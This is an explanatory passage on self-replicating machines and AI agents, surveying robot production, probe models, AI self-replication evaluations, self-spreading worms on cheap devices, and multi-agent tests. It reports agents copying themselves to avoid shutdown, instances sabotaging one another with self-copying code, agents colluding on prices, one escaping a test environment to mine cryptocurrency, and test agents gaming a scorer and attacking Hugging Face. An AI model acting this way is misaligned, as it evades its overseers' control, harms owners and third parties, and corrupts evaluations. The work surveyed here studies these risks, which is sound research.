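Robots are a long way from running such an economy. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, mainly for electronics and car factories, and that this number was doubling only every eight years. Some of these arms help make other robots, which is an old idea. Freitas and Zachary described a Japanese plant, due to open in 1980, where robots would build robots under about 100 supervisors. Production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025. In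 April 2026, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing.

If robots suddenly became much more useful, production would still take time to catch up. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Humanoids also need precision reducers, which are gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's 2025 output of reducers would have been enough for about 500,000 humanoids. In a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They largely leave out robots building robots, which would speed up production later.

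Even at Binder's pace, small advantages would spread far more slowly among factories than among software copies. If factories double every year, a heritable design that makes them multiply 10% faster would take about a century to spread from one factory in 1,000 to half of them. The factories' software could change much sooner, so if a population of machines did start to evolve, the important changes would probably be in its software.

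### Probes that drift and prey on each other

The longest-running argument about evolving machines concerns hypothetical space probes that copy themselves at each star they reach. Such probes could spread through the galaxy in a few million years. We don't see any, and one proposed explanation is that they go wrong. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a wise civilisation would never build them, because a copying error might make them multiply without limit. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes would mutate into predators, because other probes are a source of ready-made parts.

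*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how a mutation could cause some probes to prey on others. A probe that gathers raw materials must recognise its own kind so that it doesn't consume them. If the same part of its program handles both recognition and foraging, a single mutation might affect both, and the mutant would treat the original probes as raw material.

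Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that engineers can check for errors. He suggests that a simple checksum might be enough, meaning a short number calculated from a file that almost always changes if the file does. A new probe whose description failed the check would never start. Wiley points out that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Predators would also struggle to catch probes that were already travelling outwards at top speed.

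A checksum works well against random errors in the description, but it doesn't stop an AI from rewriting the description on purpose and calculating a new checksum. It doesn't protect the hardware either. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, notes that a slightly inaccurate machine tool makes slightly worse machine tools, even if the software is perfect. In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95% as well as the last, and copying stops when quality falls below 10%. Since

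0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10,

the line ends after about 45 generations. Better quality control could prevent this, but Kowald argues that builders who wanted quick results would not pay for it.

This would do little to contain factories on Earth. If the first copy takes a year, ten generations take about 13 years in Kowald's model instead of ten, and ten doublings turn one factory into about 1,000.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled what predators would do once they existed. At a single star with *R* ordinary probes and *P* predators, the numbers change at the rates

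d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *ePR* − *mP*,

where *K* is the number of ordinary probes the star can support, *b* is their birth rate, *d* and *e* describe how predators kill and multiply, and *m* is the predators' death rate. The predators' numbers hold steady when *R* = *m*/*e*. With Forgan's values, this leaves about 1,000 ordinary probes at a star that could support 20,000. In simulations of 500 connected stars, the populations settled down or kept oscillating, but plenty of ordinary probes survived. Forgan concluded that predators don't explain why we see none.

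The result is also relevant to the NASA team's suggestion of using predators to control the population. Predators that live off their prey become scarce when the prey do, so in this model they reduce the population by 95% and leave the rest. A human-run factory, however, could keep supplying predators until the last target was gone. The team had such a supply in mind, and assumed that destroying a machine takes much less time than building one.

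### What machines still have to buy

The pump factory, with its foundry and copper works, could plausibly make most of another pump factory by weight. It could cast the frames, draw the wire and perhaps assemble the pumps with robotic arms. It would still have to hire people and buy processors for its agents and precision gears and sensors for the arms. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, followed by 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff.

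Gears are easier to make than chips because they do not require clean rooms. Chip making will probably keep populations of physical machines dependent on outside suppliers for longer, since it needs so much specialised equipment for so little product. Freitas and Merkle suggest that machines that assemble products atom by atom could change this. They calculate that one proposed arm could build its own weight in about four seconds, but the arm exists only as a design.

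Until something like that works, a population of machines needs human industry to grow, but it doesn't need its owner's permission, because a supplier may sell chips to anyone who pays. Agents that copy only their software can use existing computers.

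## Tests of whether language models can copy themselves

To copy itself onto an existing computer, an agent has to get access to the machine, move its files there, install the software the model needs and start the copy. Language models could not do this in 2023, but by 2026 some could do it most of the time if people made the task easy.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The usual yardstick comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The report, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

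- make money, for example through freelance work or crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition doesn't require a system to secretly copy its own weights off its developer's computers, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights. The factory AI more or less has the first two abilities already, since its owner gave it a business and lets it rent computers.

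Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to each of four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude. The tasks ranged from looking up an election result to modifying a language model to handle longer texts. A system capable of ARA should have managed most or all of them, but the agents completed only the easiest. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't recover when something went wrong. One agent, asked to research a particular student, researched a different person with the same name.

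When a model refused a task as unethical, a person rewrote the refusal so that the run could continue. This was reasonable because the test measured what the agents could do, not what they would choose to do. Most later tests order the model to copy itself, so they don't show how often a model would do it unasked.

### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing a copy on a new computer and keeping it running there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions.

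These scores are easy to misread because they give the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will score about 50%. An agent that had to complete four such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. A real agent could often retry a failed step, so its chances would be better, but the calculation explains why the UK's AI Security Institute, which published the tests, does not claim that a model able to do each task separately could copy itself.

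The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers. Those checks are less of an obstacle for the factory AI, because its owner has already passed them for it.

### Making a whole copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process of self-replication at Fudan University in Shanghai. An agent had to create a running copy of itself on another device, and the copy had to work even if the original stopped. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy that depended on a company's server would not be independent.

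Of the 32 systems tested, 11 could copy themselves. Each had ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The best of these models ranked well below the leading closed models of the time.

The agents received an order to replicate and access to a target device with basic software installed, but no instructions on how to proceed. An attempt counted as a success once the copy was running and answering queries, so the copy did not have to replicate itself. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a forum post about an earlier paper by the same group, points out that the agents in that paper could copy their weights and software and adapt to errors but still fell short of METR's threshold.

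Pan and colleagues also describe agents that copied themselves without being explicitly told to, after discovering during an unrelated task that people intended to shut them down. This is some evidence of what models will do unasked, but we can't infer much about how common the behaviour is from a few successful cases in scenarios built to test for it.

### From 6% to 81% in a year

Pan and colleagues had arranged access to the target, but in Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents had to break into each computer before installing a working copy there. The new copy could then attack the next computer. The researchers had deliberately made the computers vulnerable, given the agents suitable tools and told them to replicate. Within twelve months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

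The 81% figure is weak evidence of how the models would perform against computers that somebody has tried to secure. The increase is more informative, because it suggests the models had become much better at completing a long series of steps without a fatal mistake.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents that can copy themselves than about the agents spreading on their own. This was partly because the copied weights came to about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit connection, and a company that monitors its network would probably notice the transfer. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought that copying something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos model this way was not currently feasible because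 it needs so much computing power.

### Fifteen television boxes

A smaller model would avoid much of this difficulty. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, studied whether such a model could spread across cheap household devices, and published their results in October 2026 as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

The researchers first bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, across them. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, so each ran a piece of it and passed the result on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. The researchers split the model themselves, so this experiment shows that the model can run on such devices but not that it could install itself there.

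In a separate test of installation, a model with 9 billion weights had to get another model running on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming PC and a small circuit board for robotics projects. It succeeded on eight. Worms are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, and the ability to install itself on different hardware is the main difference between an AI worm and an ordinary one. An ordinary worm generally fails on a device its author didn't plan for, while an AI can read the error message and try something else.

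The last experiment combined the steps. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the internet and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a fairly large one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), seven in the fifth. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

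Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate. Even if it's right, small models would be succeeding in a test that leaves out most of the difficulty of getting into real devices.

### Why the copies would take days to double

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population of such worms would take days to double. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that each copy would take a day or more. The speed of the television boxes suggests why, since they write 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. If making a copy took 50,000 tokens of planning and troubleshooting (an invented figure), the writing alone would take a day and a half.

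Failed attempts slow growth further. Suppose every copy makes one attempt a day, a fraction *q* of attempts succeed and no copies disappear. The population then doubles every

log 2 / log(1 + *q*) days.

If 45% of attempts succeed, that is 1.9 days. If 84% succeed, it is 1.1 days.

In another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, when an agent got stuck while installing a model, a fresh one took over and received the notes, error logs and failed strategies of those before it. The first generation of agents succeeded 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%, with no change to the weights. Access to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model could not identify what to ask it.

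Doubling every few days is slow for a worm, but it could still produce a large population within two months. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, once included more than two million, most of them cheap television boxes. If each copy of the model ran on 15 boxes, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. A single copy would need 17 doublings to reach that number, or 51 days at three days each, if nobody removed any copies and there were always more boxes to infect. Although spread across two million boxes, the copies would together have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny compared with a large data centre.

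Smaller models run faster but make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), a model with one billion weights wrote about 13 tokens per second on a single cheap home computer, about 33 times as fast as the 15 television boxes. It could follow simple rules, but when Saxton asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices, it tried to do so. A version four times the size would have left too little memory for the computer's normal work. Saxton tested the model with only six prompts on one evening, but the results illustrate a problem that a worm on household devices would face. A model that fits comfortably on one device may not be able to manage the copying, so the worm may need a group of devices to run a larger model.

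### Did anything copy itself?

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, rejected Anthropic's conclusions. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the worms, that the worms had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Kurtzer wrote that the test "was engineered to succeed". Other critics raised similar points, including that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server.

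Zhou and Freeman acknowledge several of these limits, which the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists. They describe the result as an upper bound on success against real devices, because each machine had an open port, a network connection that required no login. They used the separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. They also write, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The two sides therefore largely agree on what happened in the test, but disagree about whether it justifies a warning that such worms may be months away.

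Kurtzer also wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication. Whether that is fair depends on which model did the copying and which model ended up on the new machine, and both vary a lot between tests.

| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 systems tested by Pan and colleagues | the same one | 11 succeeded |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights (Palisade) | the same one | 6–19% of attempts |
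| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights (Palisade) | the same one | 33% of attempts |
| GPT-5.4 (Palisade) | a Qwen model | 33% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Palisade) | a Qwen model | 81% of attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhou and Freeman) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | all eight machines in four of five trials |

In Palisade's test, Claude installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of copying itself, because Claude's weights are not public. Any further copies would depend on Qwen's abilities. Claude succeeded in 81% of attempts, but Qwen's success rate would be somewhere between 6% and 33%. At 19%, a copy needs a little over five attempts on average to produce one successor. If people usually remove it sooner than that, the line of copies dies out.

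GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. The worm spread Llama, which was too weak to direct the next round of copying, so GLM-5.2 directed every round from its server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman worry about worms with no such central off switch. A worm like this one will need a server until a model small enough to run on the devices can direct the copying.

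An exact copy matters less for the factory AI, though, because it could use Qwen for its foundry agent, just as Claude did for its copy. It also wouldn't need to break into a computer, because it could rent one and log in. The remaining work is mostly installation, and models with only 9 billion weights can already do much of that. The tests are therefore better evidence that an AI with resources could start other agents than that a model without resources could spread by breaking into computers.

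### Earning, lasting and competing

The tests of whole copies barely measure METR's first two abilities, earning money and buying computing power, because researchers supplied the machines. RepliBench includes tasks on obtaining resources, but an agent that can rent a computer once may not be able to pay for it every month. If each copy's computer costs $500 a month and each copy earns $400, the lineage will run out of money even if it is good at installing software.

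A worm can avoid this problem by stealing its computing power. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions that runs its AI model on the processors of the computers it infects. The worm doesn't have to earn money, but every owner of an infected computer has a reason to remove it. Owners don't have that reason to remove an agent that rents their computers, as long as it pays.

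The trials were also short. Pan and colleagues stopped their larger models after two hours. If each copy had a 2% chance per day of stopping permanently because of a crash, a software update or somebody unplugging the machine, only about one in 600 would stop during a two-hour trial, but half would be gone after 34 days. RepliBench found that models were weak at keeping copies running, and a lineage with this weakness must keep replacing the copies it loses before it can grow.

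The tests also provide little evidence about evolution, since exact copies of weights can't evolve. Zhou and Freeman's notes did change from one generation to the next, and later agents did better because of what earlier ones had written. This is the Lamarckian inheritance that Müller's group expected of AI. But the experiment didn't have lineages with different notes compete and count the descendants of each, so it showed heredity but not selection.

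Tests that focus on weights also miss agents that could reproduce by copying only their text files. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives the total size of the files that define an agent built with the software OpenClaw as about 50 kilobytes. The weights in Palisade's test were roughly two million times larger. The text files are also easy to edit, so copies of them could diverge much sooner than copies of weights would.

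Finally, the copies had nothing to compete for. Zhou and Freeman's eight machines were all available, and the trial achieved its goal once a worm had reached every one. In a larger population, most suitable machines would eventually have a copy on them already. The outcome would then depend partly on whether a new copy leaves the existing one alone, shares the machine with it or deletes it.

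## Tests of how copies of one model treat each other

Two copies with the same weights can have opposite goals, because a language model takes most of its immediate goals from its instructions. The theory of shared and self-referring goals predicts that copies will cooperate if they share a goal and compete if each has its own. Researchers have tested copies in both situations, and the copies behaved as predicted only some of the time.

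### Three copies, three orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of one Claude model each had their own computer and instructions to rewrite a program on a fourth computer that all three could reach. Each had to use a different programming language, so they could not all succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic gave each trio four hours and ran 120 trios per model.

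All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They locked one another out, kept stopping one another's work and disguised their own, sometimes using malicious code that copied itself. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, where one instance shut the others out;
- passivity, where all but one gave up;
- truce, where all three agreed on a way to end the dispute;
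- unsettled, where the dispute was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the instances worked out that they were following conflicting orders and were not enemies, removed their malicious code, left written apologies, and asked for a human to step in.

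The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, and some were hostile before that. In several runs, Mythos 5 or the related Mythos Preview first locked the other agents out, and only later reversed this and negotiated. These models' greater skill at the task also made them better at defeating the other agents, so the truce came when the winning agent chose to offer one.

A truce also doesn't mean that the users got what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to hold a performance contest between their programming languages. The instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers dropped the work their users had asked for. If the factory's agents settled a dispute over copper this way, the sites would be at peace, but the owner would not have decided who got the copper.

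### One goal is not enough

Copies that share a goal don't sabotage each other, but they may still work together badly. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Agents running on the older models kept changing the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the changes. Those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 managed to share files and still get most of its changes accepted. (The games were all bad.)

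Groups also often failed to pool what their members knew. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four had seen favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these favoured the right option when combined. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. This supports Hanson's objection to superorganisms, that agents with the same values can still coordinate poorly if each has seen different things.

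These weaknesses may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to coordinate rather than keep relying on clever prompts.

### Rivals that cooperate anyway

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents run competing shops. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. The agents had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without an agreement, shops in this position should undercut one another until little profit is left. But when Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

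Copies with self-referring goals sometimes cooperate very well, at somebody else's expense. Cutting their communications may not prevent this. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents can also coordinate through a shared file store, even when nobody has told them it is shared. The factory's owner may be relying on the agents' bids to show which site needs copper most. If the agents collude on their bids, the owner loses that information, although the bidding may look much the same.

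The evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model cooperate because they recognise each other as copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four copies of a model play a game in which each received 10 points a round and could put any of them into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed gave the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 to the copy that contributed it. In some games the copies knew they were playing against themselves, and in others they knew only that they were playing against AI agents.

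Knowing that it was playing with copies of itself made Claude Sonnet 4 give up to 2.5 points more per round when its instructions favoured the common good, but made no significant difference when they favoured its own score. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 gave more to its copies and Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o did not change significantly. These models are now old, but the results give little support to the idea that AIs will favour their closest relatives as ants do.

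### Exhausting a resource without hostility

Copies often make the same choice even when they have thousands of options. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave the first version of their code the same name. In another experiment, agents could build anything they liked, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

This is harmless for names but causes problems when agents need something limited. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with a fixed capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This can happen without any agent trying to make the others fail. If the others ask constantly, an agent that asks once a minute will probably never get a slot, and every copy can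 work this out.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, separated this effect from rivalry. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs that get done is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2),

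which is eight at best. All nine agents saw the same correct evidence that A, which had been down, was working again. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so six jobs got done and B stood idle.

The agents had identical information and couldn't see one another's choices, so the reasoning that led one to choose A led the rest to choose it too. Selfishness doesn't explain this, because a purely selfish agent that foresaw the other eight choosing A would have switched to B, where it was certain of a place, rather than accept a two-in-three chance at A.

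Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number and no instructions for using it. When the nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents all had different numbers, they finished 7.25 jobs on average. When they all had the same number, they finished only 5.12, fewer than the 6.00 they finished with no number. Different numbers also helped a Gemini model, but every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent still went to A.

Using several companies' models may not stop agents from acting alike, because agents in the same position can react the same way. In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), agents from different model families started with the same holdings, ran short of cash at about the same time and reacted similarly. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that mixing models and letting them learn caused more overloads when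 there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but fewer when there was room for more. Those models were tiny, so the threshold may be different for current ones.

Resources that renew themselves can fail in another way. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a model each manage a site with spare electricity by day and too little at night. The sites could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full. Each copy's instructions were to keep its own site supplied, with a warning that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone. In the scarcest of the main settings, a reserve of *S* kilowatt-hours regained

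0.611 × *S* × (1 − *S*/60)

each day. That is 9.2 kilowatt-hours when the reserve is half full, 8.1 when it has fallen to 20 and 5.1 when it has fallen to 10. The four sites together were short of 11 a night. If they took all of it, the reserve would shrink, regain less the next day and run out in about ten rounds.

The copies lasted somewhat longer than that, but they emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, whether they were GPT, Gemini or Grok models. If wear is ignored, the sites could have kept the reserve steady if each had given up about half a kilowatt-hour a night, or 5% of its demand. When the reserve refilled fast enough to cover the shortfall, the copies preserved it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Users who valued each round at 95% of the one before would preserve the reserve, and those who valued it at 90% would drain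 it. The copies behaved like the more impatient users, though the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was impatience or poor planning.

The two experiments call for different remedies. The nine agents at the servers needed to make different choices, and a random number was sometimes enough. The four sites needed to take less copper, because the reserve would have run out even if they had taken too much in different ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people have preserved fisheries and pastures with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with each offence. The factory's owner could do the same with copper, as long as the agents can't get around the quotas.

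### Conflict from instructions and conflict from selection

In Anthropic's test, three instances came into conflict over the program because Anthropic had given them incompatible jobs. A person could have ended the conflict by withdrawing two of those jobs. What happened in one run did not affect which agents took part in the next, so the test involved no selection.

Selection can produce conflict without anyone ordering it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for three games, under instructions to favour either themselves or the group. They then simulated 512 users who each ran one of these strategies. After each set of games, a user could copy another user's model and type of instruction, and was more likely to do so if that other user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000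 generations. The table gives the average share of users with group-minded instructions at the end, and all users' total earnings on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4: group-minded users | Groups of 4: total earnings | Groups of 64: group-minded users | Groups of 64: total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
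| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because of how the payments work. In the first game, each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives the group 2 to split equally. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half the users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will be all cooperators, compared with practically no groups of 64.

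This is a breeder scenario, since the simulated users decide what to copy. Each user imitates somebody who is doing better, and the group does badly as a side effect. The result also depends on users seeing one another's earnings and switching freely, which real customers do less readily. Still, an owner who tells every site to copy the most profitable site's instructions could start the same process. Withdrawing one bad set of instructions wouldn't end it, because the next most profitable site's instructions may be nearly as selfish.

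### When giving way has a price

Anthropic's instances had little to lose by yielding because the program belonged to somebody else, their computers cost them nothing, and the run ended after four hours. A foundry agent that gives up copper makes fewer castings, earns less and can afford fewer successors, so it might be less willing to agree to a truce than an instance that is only translating a program. Tests that assign agents their goals and lend them computers can't measure this difference.

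The simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* comes closer. Its agents reproduced without being told to, held the energy they competed for, and died when it ran out. In one test, two agents with little energy were placed next to each other with no other energy available, and either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The Claude models never attacked, and one of them shared its energy in 83% of trials. But the percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. Adding one sentence that called the situation a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%, so the test may measure how a model interprets the scenario more than how it would act with resources of its own.

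Even a very high rate of truces might not keep a large population peaceful. Suppose the factory's 300 agents form 100 groups of three, each group has one serious dispute a week, and 98% of disputes end in a truce. About 100 disputes a year would then end some other way. If the winners keep what they seize and use it to start more agents, selection could favor aggression if it came from something in the winners' notes or instructions, which their successors can inherit. If the winners fought only by chance, their successors would be no more aggressive than other agents. Anthropic's test can't distinguish these cases because none of the instances left successors.

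## What has happened outside the laboratory

In Anthropic's tests the agents had no resources of their own to lose, but a few agents outside the laboratory have handled real money. For about a month in spring 2025, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius received some starting money, instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and could hire workers by the hour from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial.

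### A shopkeeper that could not pay

Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and bought a lot of metal cubes that it sold at a loss. In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices before quoting them. By December 2025, the business rarely had a losing week and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025).

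It also had two more agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as chief executive. Anthropic and Andon Labs added both, so this isn't evidence that an AI with a business would create other agents by itself. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

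When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire people.

Strictly speaking, Claudius was not a resource-holding AI, because it could not make payments and a human checked every purchase. It could still lose its owner's money through discounts, refunds and gifts, which needed no human approval. But the owner could always step in, and the people running the project took back control when staff convinced Claudius that one of them had been elected chief executive.

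### Wallets, tokens and mined coins

Cryptocurrency can let an AI make payments without a human. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it without asking a bank. A person who also knows the AI's key can therefore empty its wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money.

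Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, gave its agents their own wallets and social media accounts. They were meant to raise money by issuing cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and start successor agents. This joins the first two links of the chain, holding resources and using them to make other agents. However, people designed the breeding system and speculators supplied the money, so a lineage could last only as long as people wanted its tokens.

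In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an AI that leaves its developer's computers and pays for its own hardware. Aguirre says there would then be "no one to turn you off". This is a bit too strong, since the company that owns the hardware could still turn the AI off. But the company would need to know what it was hosting, and would lose a paying customer.

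An agent might also get money by mining, which means using processors to do calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Somebody else was paying for the processors and could stop the agent by cutting off its access.

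This matters because an agent could use the coins to rent more processors, which could mine more coins. It could grow this way only if mining earned more than the processors cost. Suppose an hour on a rented processor costs $2 and produces 20 cents' worth of coins. An agent that pays the rent loses $1.80 an hour, while one that uses somebody else's processor without paying gains 20 cents. At such prices, mining can support an agent only while someone else is paying for the processors. The agent would also have to control the wallet that received the coins, and there is no report that this agent spent any or used them to start a copy.

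### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The largest known case of agents acting as a group did not involve money. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't let anyone in.

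OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them turned a shared store of software into a message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

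The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. So they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. They could have submitted their calculated flags on the first day.

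The agents divided up the work much as people would. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and many agents passed on parts of the assignments they received. They had conventions for who owned a shared tool and who could veto a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But coordination often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

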